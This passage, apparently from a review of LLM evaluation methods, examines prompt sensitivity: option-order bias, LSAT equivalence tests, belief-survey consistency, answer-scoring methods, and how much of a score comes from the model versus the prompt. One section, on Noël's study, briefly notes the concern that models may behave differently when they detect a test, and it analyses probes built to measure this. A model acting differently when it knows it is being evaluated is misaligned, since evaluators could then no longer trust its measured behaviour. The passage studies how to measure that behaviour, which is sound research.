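Taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts removed the bias, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 both chose each set 50% of the time. Brucks and Toubia point out that choosing at random would give the same result. They checked accuracy separately on single words, using a rough computed measure of similarity as the standard, and found that combining prompts improved accuracy.

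Suppose the shop's model can classify 80% of messages correctly and picks the first team on the list for the rest. If Billing always comes first, the model gets every Billing message right and 80% of the others. Its accuracy is 94% in a test where 70% of the messages concern billing, and 82% where only 10% do. If the shop shuffles the teams for every message, accuracy averages 85% in both tests, because the first team is the right one for a quarter of the messages the model cannot classify. Shuffling makes the score independent of where the right answer usually appears in the list. It does not help the model classify more messages, and the 85% score is still higher than the 80% it can classify.

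### Equivalence tests on a law school exam

The strongest evidence that some newer models are insensitive to the prompt comes from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from ten past tests, with three prompts. The minimal prompt had no system message and a simple request for the answer. The second had a system message that described the model as an expert LSAT instructor and set out a method for eliminating wrong answers. The third had a system message requiring one letter and nothing else.

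Finding no significant difference between prompts would not show that they work equally well, because a small test can miss a large effect. Ku therefore also used equivalence tests, which start from the assumption that the prompts do differ. The researcher chooses a margin, here 2 points, and runs two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out that the first prompt is better by 2 points or more, and the other tries to rule out that it is worse by 2 points or more. The prompts count as equivalent only if both succeed. At the 5% level, this requires

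|d| + 1.645 × SE < 2

where d is the measured difference in points and SE is its standard error.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Each model had nine equivalence tests, apparently one for each pair of prompts on the full set and on each of its two sections, logical reasoning and reading comprehension.

| Model | Minimal | Expert and method | Letter only | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
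| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 5 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 0 |

The models at the bottom failed because their answers were too variable for the test to rule out a 2-point difference, not because their scores moved a lot. When Ku shuffled the answer options, the 7B model got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 right only in the shuffled order. That much change gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. Since 1.645 standard errors is 2.8 points, the model would have failed a 2-point equivalence test even if its two scores had been identical.

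Those 308 changed answers are also weak evidence of option-order bias. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, and when Ku asked the 7B model each question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them, so much of the change would probably have occurred without shuffling. After shuffling, GPT-5's result changed on five of the 1,037 questions and Claude Opus 4's on eleven.

Ku also ran the prompts on the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, which came out after all the models' training data ended. The 8B model scored 53% with the minimal prompt and 70% with the letter-only prompt, a significant difference. But the minimal prompt did slightly better on the 1,037 questions, so the 17-point gap on the shorter test was apparently mostly luck.

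#### How far the near-perfect scores limit the result

The leading models scored close to the maximum, so a different prompt could not have improved their scores much. GPT-5, for example, missed only about 12 questions with the minimal prompt, so no other prompt could have raised its score by as much as 2 points. A bad prompt could have lowered it by much more, but neither of the other two prompts did. The results therefore show that these two prompts did no serious harm on this exam.

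These results are weaker evidence about harder tasks. If GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 96.8%, its errors would almost triple and the log-odds of a right answer would fall by 1.0. The same fall in log-odds would take a model from 60% to 36%, so a margin that looks strict near 100% could allow a large prompt effect on harder tasks. The measured difference for GPT-5 was about two questions, much smaller than the margin, and would correspond to a fall from 60% to 56%. These conversions are rough because they treat all questions as equally hard.

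Reasoning is a likely cause of the stability. The letter-only prompt restricted the visible reply, but the models could still work through the question beforehand. GPT-3.5 could not, and in Rouzegar and Makrehchi's experiments its score on mathematics depended heavily on whether it wrote out its reasoning. Turning reasoning off lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the 1,037 questions from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. Running all three prompts with reasoning off would show whether reasoning also makes the models less sensitive to differences in the prompt.

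Some of the 1,037 questions may have been in the training data, and the prompt probably has less effect on a model that has memorized the answer. Ku argues against this because the leading models did about as well on the April 2025 test, but its 77 questions are too few to test equivalence within 2 points. All eight models date from 2025, and Ku's finding may not apply to every newer model and task. Lin found that GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 23 points when the definitions of nonsense labels moved to the user message.

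### Questions of fact and questions of belief

A strong model can find the right answer to an LSAT question however the question is laid out, but a question about values has no single right answer to find. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared factual questions with belief questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The factual questions came from MMLU, ARC and a test of cultural knowledge, and the belief questions came from the World Values Survey, the Political Compass Test and ValueBench.

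For each question and each type of change to the prompt, the researchers calculated

consistency = (number of times the most common answer appeared) / (number of valid prompt variants)

If nine of ten variants produce the same answer, consistency is 0.9, whether or not that answer is right. The table gives averages over the four model families.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief questions | Gap |
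|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent wording | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 |

The option-order figures may understate consistency. Kamal and colleagues say they translated substituted labels back to the original letters before comparing answers, but they do not make clear whether they did the same for reordered options. If they did not, a model that always chose the same content would appear inconsistent, because the letter beside that content would change. The consistency of 0.485 on factual questions could then occur even if the choices never changed. Excluding option order, the averages are 0.910 for factual questions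 and 0.863 for belief questions, so most of the gap remains.

Layout accounts for nearly half of what remains, more than any other change. Changing separators, spacing and capitals affected belief questions much more than factual ones, while replacing words with near-synonyms affected both about equally. Kamal and colleagues suggest that when a question has no right answer, the model may use small features of the prompt as clues to the kind of answer wanted. Alternatively, the model may have only a slight preference between "agree" and "strongly agree", so any change to the prompt can switch its choice.

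The pattern may not hold for every model family. The type of prompt change had a weaker statistical effect on Qwen's answers to the Political Compass Test than on its answers to ARC's science questions. The paper names only model families, not versions or sizes, so it cannot show whether the gap is smaller in newer or larger models. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model with stable exam scores will give stable survey answers. Researchers need to repeat a survey with different prompts before they report a model's political views.

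### Are people just as sensitive?

People's answers to surveys also depend on wording and order. If human annotators shift as much as models do when the instructions change, prompt sensitivity might be a normal feature of judgement rather than a defect of models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* by giving the same ten versions of the instructions to people and to five open models (two Llama 3 models, Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B and Falcon3-7B). The two tasks were rating how offensive a comment is and naming the emotion in a text.

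For each text and version, they collected answers from ten people and 100 answers from each model. They measured how far the mix of answers shifted from the mix under the basic instructions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is zero when the two are identical. The average shift was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, so people seem more sensitive.

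Small sample size probably explains much of the human figure. Each version went to a different group of ten people, and two groups that small will usually give somewhat different answers even with identical instructions. A model's distribution is much steadier with 100 answers per version. The table shows how this affects the results for particular changes.

| Change | Task | People | Models (range) | Significant for people? |
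|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction in the list of labels | offensiveness | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 | no |
| Reversed labels | offensiveness | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 | yes |
| Different number of steps on the scale | offensiveness | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 | yes |
| Different conjunction in the list of labels | emotion | 0.32 | 0.02–0.04 | no |
| Typing errors in the labels | emotion | 0.34 | 0.14–0.35 | yes |
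| Request to take care | emotion | 0.34 | 0.04–0.09 | yes |
| Synonyms for the labels | emotion | 0.44 | 0.35–0.48 | yes |

Changing a conjunction, for example by adding "or" before the last label, should hardly affect anyone, yet the human figure was above 0.3 in both tasks. That is probably close to the shift that small samples produce without any real effect, and most other human figures are barely higher. The human averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the changes, compared with 0.14 for the models. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less brittle, and this difference in spread supports them better than the raw averages do. Measuring the models on ten answers per text as well, or giving the basic instructions to two separate groups of people, would make the comparison between people and models fairer.

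People's answers also shifted significantly in eight of the 18 comparisons that used the basic instructions, when chance alone would produce about one such shift. Reversing the labels shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and typing errors in the labels shifted their choice of emotion. Li and colleagues still conclude that, overall, people are less affected by both kinds of change than models are. The tests treated all answers as independent, but each person rated about 20 texts, so some of the eight shifts may reflect differences between the groups of people.

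Some shifts in ratings are reasonable for both people and models, because changing the number of steps on a scale or replacing a label with a near-synonym slightly changes the question. In both tasks, a change of this kind produced the largest shift in people's ratings. Reversing the labels doesn't change the question, but it moved Mixtral-8x7B's offensiveness ratings by 0.48, more than any change moved people's ratings on that task.

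Measuring a model with a single prompt is still risky even though people are also sensitive to how a question is presented. Survey researchers have long known that option order affects people, so they usually vary it across respondents. A model used in place of respondents needs at least the same precaution. When a task has a right answer, such as routing a double charge to Billing, a model that changes its choice when the list is reversed is wrong at least once, even if a person would have done the same.

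## Experiments that change only how the answer is read

Some of the spread in results from prompt experiments could come from the scoring rather than the model's choices. Researchers can test this by keeping the models, items and prompts fixed and changing only how they read the answers.

### Five ways to read a choice

| Method | How it works | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | accepts a reply only if it equals the option's name or letter | rejects a right choice with any extra words |
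| Pattern extraction | searches for a phrase such as "the answer is" and takes what follows | misses other phrasings, or takes an option the reply only mentions |
| Judging model | a second model reads the reply | misreads replies, or accepts ones that software could not use |
| Option likelihood | compares the probabilities the model gives to the options | can disagree with what the model would write |
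| Activation probe | a classifier predicts the answer from the model's internal activity | can find information that the model does not use |

Evaluators often combine these methods. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to read every reply, and tried five patterns in order only when the model gave no result. One pattern takes a letter followed by a full stop at the start of a line as the answer, so a reply that repeats the whole list before choosing could count as A.

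Pattern extraction can distort a comparison of models even when they follow the format closely. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and a letter. They compared scores from pattern extraction with labels from a large judging model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 replies. On six multiple-choice tests, pattern extraction lowered Qwen3-32B's measured accuracy by 24 points on average and its rank by almost 18 places, but it did not lower Gemma-3-27B's accuracy. Nearly all of Qwen3-32B's replies contained the phrase, and nearly all its loss came from replies in which something other than the bare letter followed the phrase, perhaps the letter and the text of the option.

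A judging model can score replies much more or much less accurately than pattern matching. The table shows the percentage of replies for which each scorer agreed with the reference labels on whether the reply was right.

| Scorer | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 89.0 | 88.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as judge | 50.2 | 50.2 | 65.9 |
| JudgeLM-33B, trained for judging | 65.4 | 66.6 | 73.5 |
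| Gemma-3-12B as judge | 99.4 | 98.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 99.1 | 98.6 | 95.3 |

The smallest judge did no better than a coin toss on two of the tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models were right only about 32% of the time, so a scorer that marked every reply wrong would have been right about 68% of the time, the same as the pattern. Even the good judges misjudged 5% to 8% of the GPQA replies.

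Replies that change their answer partway through are a particular risk when extracting answers. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 answers extracted by a model and found one clear error, where the extractor kept an earlier answer that was later revised in the same reply.

### Comparing the likelihood of each option

An evaluator can avoid reading replies by measuring how likely the model is to produce each option. For an option made of tokens o₁ to oₘ after a prompt x, the score is

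log P(o | x) = Σ log P(oₜ | x, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues that this method leaves no reply to misread and gives the same result every time.

One problem with this method is that two reasonable scoring rules can pick different answers from the same model when the options differ in length. Suppose the shop's model gives "Billing" a probability of 0.45 and "Technical" 0.40, and follows "Technical" with "Support" 98% of the time. If each word is one token, "Billing" wins by 0.45 to 0.39. Evaluators often correct for length by dividing each option's log probability by its number of tokens. "Technical Support" then wins with a geometric mean of 0.63 per token, because its second word is very likely to follow the first.

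In *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected*, Alhazmi and Jiang (2026) considered two likelihood methods and a choice between labels. The model must fill a gap in a summary of a news article with one of five abstract words, as in "Abenomics: The ___ and the risks".

- In the first method, they put each word in the gap and take its probability there. A model that reads from left to right computes this before it reaches "and the risks", so those words cannot affect the score.
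- The second method adds each word at the end of the text and corrects for length.
- The third shows the model all five words and asks for a number from 0 to 4.

They used the third in all their experiments, arguing that common words and differing lengths skew the other two, but they published no scores for those two. Their label choice also relies on likelihood, since they take the number with the highest probability, but the model sees all the options together and the labels are equally short.

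Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did publish a comparison between likelihood scoring and written answers. These are average accuracies over their 36 models, in percent:

| Test | Likelihood | Written, letter only | Written, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 46.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1 | 38.0 | 44.3 |
| GPQA | 25.9 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

Reasoning explains little of the gap on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, because the models did almost as well when told to write only the letter. The size of the gap probably depends on details such as whether the method scores letters or full answers, so other likelihood methods may do better.

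A common shortcut is to compare only the probabilities that the model gives each option letter as the first token of its reply. This works badly for a chat model that would start with "The" or "Sure". In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by its written answers, although Mistral-7B scored about 53% both ways. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scores were also more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased towards particular options than written answers were. These models are old, but the shortcut could make any model seem more sensitive to the prompt than it is.

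### How much prompt sensitivity a judge removes

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested four small open models plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in wording, option labels and requested answer format. Hua and colleagues compared "heuristic" scoring, which used option likelihood on the multiple-choice tests, with the verdicts of a judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was given the question, the right answer and the model's reply.

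The most striking case is Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge's scoring, it averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The paper gives the judged range as 0.17 (17 points), but twelve scores with a standard deviation that small cannot span more than about 2.5 points, so the intended figure is probably 0.017. The lowest likelihood score, 25%, is what random guessing would score with four options. With that template, the option probabilities apparently contained almost no information about what Gemma would have answered.

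The model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both templates rank the models identically. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

| Test | Models | Heuristic | Rank correlation, heuristic | Rank correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 |
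| OpenbookQA | 4 | likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | extraction rules | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result suggests that well-made rules can be as good as a judge when both read the model's written reply. The rules in that test recognized equivalent ways of writing an answer. On the multiple-choice tests, switching from likelihood scoring to a judge also changed the model's task, because the model doesn't write an answer under likelihood scoring. Those results are strong evidence against likelihood scoring for these models, but they do not show that every rule for reading text exaggerates prompt sensitivity.

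Scores can also stay stable while individual answers change. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each multiple-choice test under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA questions. The replies used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the changes. Comparing only two templates gives each answer fewer chances to change. Based on the published agreement statistics, correctness would differ between two templates on about 4% of the ARC-Challenge questions and at most 16% of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which fits the ARC-Challenge results better than the GPQA results.

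The judge's verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the annotators' on multiple choice, but less well on NarrativeQA's free-text answers. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the ARC-Challenge scores, except when Gemini had judged its own replies. The standard deviation of those scores across templates was 2.0 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of judge added some apparent prompt sensitivity.

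A more serious limitation for some uses is that a judge accepts answers in the wrong form. If the shop's model replies "I'd pass this to the people who handle billing", a judge would mark it right, but routing software that expects a team name would fail to deliver the message. In Rouzegar and Makrehchi's experiments, moving an instruction nearly halved GPT-3.5's valid answers on ARC while its F1 rose, and a judge would have hidden the drop in valid answers.

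### Eleven cases and five allowed verdicts

Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, describe software that recommends one of five actions for a company's planned change to a product or policy: ship, revise, delay, segment (apply different rules to different groups) or mitigate (go ahead with added safeguards). They gave three Qwen3 models the same 11 cases under two prompts and scored the verdicts with the same code.

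With the software's normal prompt, the models got between 6 and 8 cases right. With a generic prompt, they returned verdicts that weren't on the list, such as "delay_release", "proceed_with_mitigations" and "rollback", and accuracy fell sharply. The largest change was in a 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned for this software. It got 0 cases right with the generic prompt and 8 (73%) with the normal one.

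With only eleven cases, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 43% to 90% for 8 right and 0% to 26% for none. All eight changes went in the same direction, which would happen less than 1% of the time if neither prompt were better, or about 2% of the time after allowing for having chosen the most extreme of three models. The prompt very probably mattered, but 73 points is only a rough estimate of how much.

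The result is also weak evidence about the model's judgement. The code accepted only exact matches, so accuracy could not exceed the valid-answer rate. "Delay_release" plainly means delay, and a more lenient scorer might have given the model credit for it where delay was right. "Rollback" is harder to match to an option. Khedar and colleagues published no lenient score, and they treat the generic prompt only as a test of format. They suggest that fine-tuning had made the model's output depend heavily on the usual prompt, which would explain why it did best with that prompt and worst without it.

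In a larger test on 50 cases in the same study, Khedar and colleagues added prompt text that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging. This text had an effect that scoring cannot explain.

| Model | Usual prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62% | 78% |

All of these models' verdicts were readable under both prompts, so the gains came from changes in what the models chose. Sonnet had recommended "mitigate" in 36 of the 50 cases, though it was the right answer in only 10, and the added text reduced that to 16. A more forgiving scorer would not have revealed this problem. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers labelled the cases in a single pass with help from Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested.

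### Right answers in the activations, wrong answers in the output

Evaluators can also look for an answer in a model's internal activity before the model writes one. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained linear probes to predict the right option from this activity just before the model answered. Where a probe is right and the model is wrong, they say the model has knowledge it failed to use. The table shows each model's accuracy and how many points higher the probe scored.

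| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's gain | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

The large gains do not show that the models could have given those answers if asked differently. Park and colleagues trained the probes on the right answers to other questions from the same test, so a probe can learn which answers tend to be right on that test. In BBQ, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. In two parts of the test, Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38% to 51%. A probe could become a good deal more accurate just by learning to prefer that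 option. Probes trained on one test often worked poorly on another, which also suggests that they had learned something narrower than a general record of what the model knows.

Information in the activations can help a model answer only if the rest of the model can use it. Park and colleagues tested this by shifting the activations so that the model's choice would follow the probe, and Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 57% to 74%. The later layers can evidently use the signal once it is moved to where they respond to it. But the shift also brings in what the probe learned from labelled answers, so it is more like a little extra training than a better prompt. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without options, the same kind of shift raised its accuracy by only 2.5 points.

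The mathematics results suggest that letting a model write out its answer is a simpler way to find hidden ability than probing its activity. Qwen scored 48% when it had to pick an option directly, and the probe reached only 50%. When Qwen could write out an answer without being given options, it got 92% of GSM8K questions right. Almost none of this ability was detectable in its activity before the first word, perhaps because the model works out the answer as it writes.

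### When an invalid answer counts against ability

In a working product, an unusable reply is a failure whatever caused it. Some evaluators apply the same standard to general tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts replies with no extractable answer as wrong, because following the format is partly a test of following instructions in the language being tested. Improving the extraction rules for Korean and rescoring the replies hardly changed the ranking of the models.

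An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can tell the options apart should first try to recover its choice, as two SmolLM2 models in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study show. On ARC-Easy, where guessing earns about 25%, the pattern gave the 135-million-parameter model less than 2% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model at most 21%. The published differences between pattern and judge imply that the smaller model was right about 25% of the time and the larger one at least 79%. The larger model's low score was due only to the form of its answers. Correcting for form also raised the smaller model's score, but only to the level of guessing.

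A score well below chance suggests that something other than lack of knowledge is lowering it, since random guessing would score about chance. In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral-7B averaged 59% on two tests when it had to answer with a letter, but only 4%, well below chance, when it had to give the option's text.

Those figures are accuracies among valid replies, with zero recorded if no reply is valid. Do and colleagues consider such an estimate reliable if

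valid-answer rate ≥ 1 / (1 + n(ε/vs)²)

where n is the number of items, ε the acceptable error, s the standard deviation of the scores on valid replies, and v the critical value, about 2 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 items, an accuracy of 80% and an acceptable error of 5 points, a valid-answer rate of only 20% would pass.

That is too generous, because the formula treats the valid replies as a random sample of all replies, and invalid replies tend to come from harder questions. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B left out the required phrase in 0.1% of replies on ARC-Challenge and 25% on GPQA. OLMo-3-32B left it out in 0.3% and 51%. Some of these replies may have hit the limit of 2,048 tokens before reaching an answer. Picking a random option when no answer is found, as in *ABCD* (2026), avoids dropping hard questions but pulls the score towards chance.

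A better test is to rerun the invalid items with the options restated, a higher token limit or an output restricted to the list. If the model then chooses correctly more often than chance, the original failures were at least partly due to format. If it scores at chance across several reasonable prompts, the evaluator has good reason to count the failures against its ability. The evaluator can match off-list verdicts such as "delay_release" to listed options, provided the matching rules are set before looking at the correct answers. A reply that names two teams should still be marked wrong, because accepting it would mean choosing for the model. Refusals should be counted separately, because they don't show whether the model could have chosen correctly.

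## Statistical studies that separate the model's share of a score from the prompt's

Even when a program reads every reply correctly, a score still depends on the model, the prompt and the items in the test. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for human tests and ratings, is a way to estimate how much each of these contributes. Researchers write a model's score with one prompt as a sum:

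score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + item error

The model effect is the model's average over all suitable prompts minus the overall average. The prompt effect is the amount by which a prompt raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction is the extra gain or loss when a prompt suits a particular model unusually well or badly. Item error arises because a test contains only a sample of the possible items.

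Suppose the shop tests two models with two prompts, on so many messages that item error is negligible. These invented scores show the results with and without an interaction:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no interaction | 83% | 73% | 78% |
| Model B, no interaction | 77% | 67% | 72% |
| Model A, with interaction | 79% | 77% | 78% |
| Model B, with interaction | 81% | 63% | 72% |

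Without an interaction, prompt 1 adds 10 points to each model's score, so A leads by 6 points whichever prompt the shop uses. With the interaction, B leads by 2 points on prompt 1 and A leads by 14 on prompt 2, although the averages are the same.

More test items cannot remove the interaction between model and prompt. If the shop ran only prompt 1 on a million messages, it would measure B's 2-point lead with that prompt very precisely but still be wrong about which model is better across prompts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about tests scored by judging models. If some judges favour some systems, only more judges can reduce the resulting error.

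Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had language models judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Messing then calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals using one judge and one prompt. The intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra data had narrowed them around the result for that one judge and prompt.

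### How many prompts a comparison needs

If an evaluator tests every model with the same n prompts and averages the scores, the reliability of the comparison, leaving item error aside, is

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n)

where V_model is the variance of the model effects and V_interaction the variance of the interactions. The prompt effect does not appear because it is the same for every model. A reliability of 1 means that the averages differ only because the models do, and a value near 0 means that nearly all the differences come from the choice of prompts.

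| Interaction variance | Reliability, 1 prompt | Reliability, 9 prompts | Prompts needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of model variance | 0.80 | 0.97 | 3 |
| equal to model variance | 0.50 | 0.90 | 9 |
| four times model variance | 0.20 | 0.69 | 36 |

If the effects are normally distributed, a comparison with a reliability of 0.5 ranks two randomly chosen models correctly 75% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.9 does so about 90% of the time. Reliability also depends on which models the evaluator compares. Models of similar ability have a small V_model, so telling them apart takes more prompts.

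The results in *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) give a rough idea of the two shares for selection tasks. The researchers tested 11 open models on 15 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with an average of 175 paraphrases of each task's instruction. They used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings of the models agreed across paraphrases. W is 1 if the ranking is the same under every prompt and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 across the tasks.

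With so many prompts, W is almost equal to the average rank correlation between two prompts, which is a rough estimate of the reliability of a single prompt. By that estimate, an evaluator would need between two and six prompts to reach a reliability of 0.9. But these models are old and vary widely in ability, so comparing today's closely matched models could require many more.

### Noël's analysis of "evaluation awareness" probes

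Some researchers worry that a model could behave differently when it detects a test, so they try to measure this detection from the model's internal activity. They compute a direction by averaging the activity on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. The model's probe score is how well this direction separates new items labelled as tests from those labelled as real use. It does not measure accuracy on a selection task.

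*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) paired each of six evaluation framings with each of six ordinary-use framings, making 36 pairs, and put identical task text inside each. Across four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The reliability of a comparison using one pair was 0.018. By the bell-curve calculation above, such a comparison would put two models in the right order about 54% of the time.

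Unlimited items would raise the reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. Kendall's W across the 36 pairs was 0.07. The correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. Two earlier studies found opposite trends with size, and both results fall within that range.

Noël recommends about nine prompts to reach a reliability of 0.80, assuming that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. The Qwen2.5 models differed less when Noël measured them, and with those smaller differences no number of prompts would be enough, because item error alone keeps the reliability below 0.80. Noël's formula implies that reaching 0.80 would take more than three times as many items, as well as many more prompts. For another model family, OLMo-2, ten prompts would be enough, based on the measured variances.

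A stricter analysis of the Qwen2.5 results put the requirement at 56 evaluation framings. The 36 pairs reuse the same 12 framings, so they are not independent prompts. Treating them as independent gave the full design a reliability of 0.629 instead of the correct 0.257. The same mistake is possible with any set of prompts built by combining a few features, such as the 32 prompts that Brucks and Toubia used to study option order.

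Four models are also too few to estimate V_model well. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety tests of five or six models and reports a reliability of 0.58 in one analysis, with an interval from 0 to 0.87. Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families. The model's share of the variance was small in both, although the exact figures varied.

The items may partly explain why the model's share was only 0.8%. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two kinds of item apart almost perfectly, so a probe could score well by detecting the format of the text, which may have little to do with differences between models. The 0.8% is therefore a poor guide to how much of an exam score is due to the model.

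### The same analysis on a multiple-choice test

Messing breaks down the variance of estimated accuracy by source for an ordinary selection task, using 200 MMLU questions, four prompts and three models. The table shows how much each source contributed.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of questions within a subject | 72.2% |
| Differences between subjects | 7.7% |
| Questions that suit particular models | 10.5% |
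| Differences between models | 6.7% |
| All three prompt terms together | 2.7% |

The model's share is small here too, but mainly because some questions are much harder than others. A question that is hard for every model lowers all their scores without changing their ranking, and a prompt effect shared by all models also leaves the ranking unchanged. Rankings can change only through the 10.5% from questions that suit particular models and whatever portion of the 2.7% is an interaction between model and prompt.

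These shares apply to an average over four prompts. With one prompt, the prompt terms would be four times as large and could disturb the ranking about as much as the choice of questions does. Using all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would shrink the error from the choice of questions about seventyfold but would not reduce the interaction with the prompt.

Messing left a fifth prompt out of this analysis. That prompt didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researcher accepts as equivalent and on how the program scores unfinished replies.

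Interactions can be larger when models work as agents. Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks in which 17 models ran under six harnesses. A harness includes the tools and the program that runs the agent as well as the system prompt. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so two equally good models could easily differ by almost 10 points under a single harness. The leaderboard's intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs once Messing included the interaction.

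### Why another breakdown gives prompts a much larger share

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute about half the variance to prompts for most of the open models they tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They analysed each model separately and scored each answer as right or wrong. The variance they attribute to prompts is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across items, where pᵢ is the share of prompts with which the model answers item i correctly. This value is 0 for an item the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0.25 for one it gets right with half the prompts.

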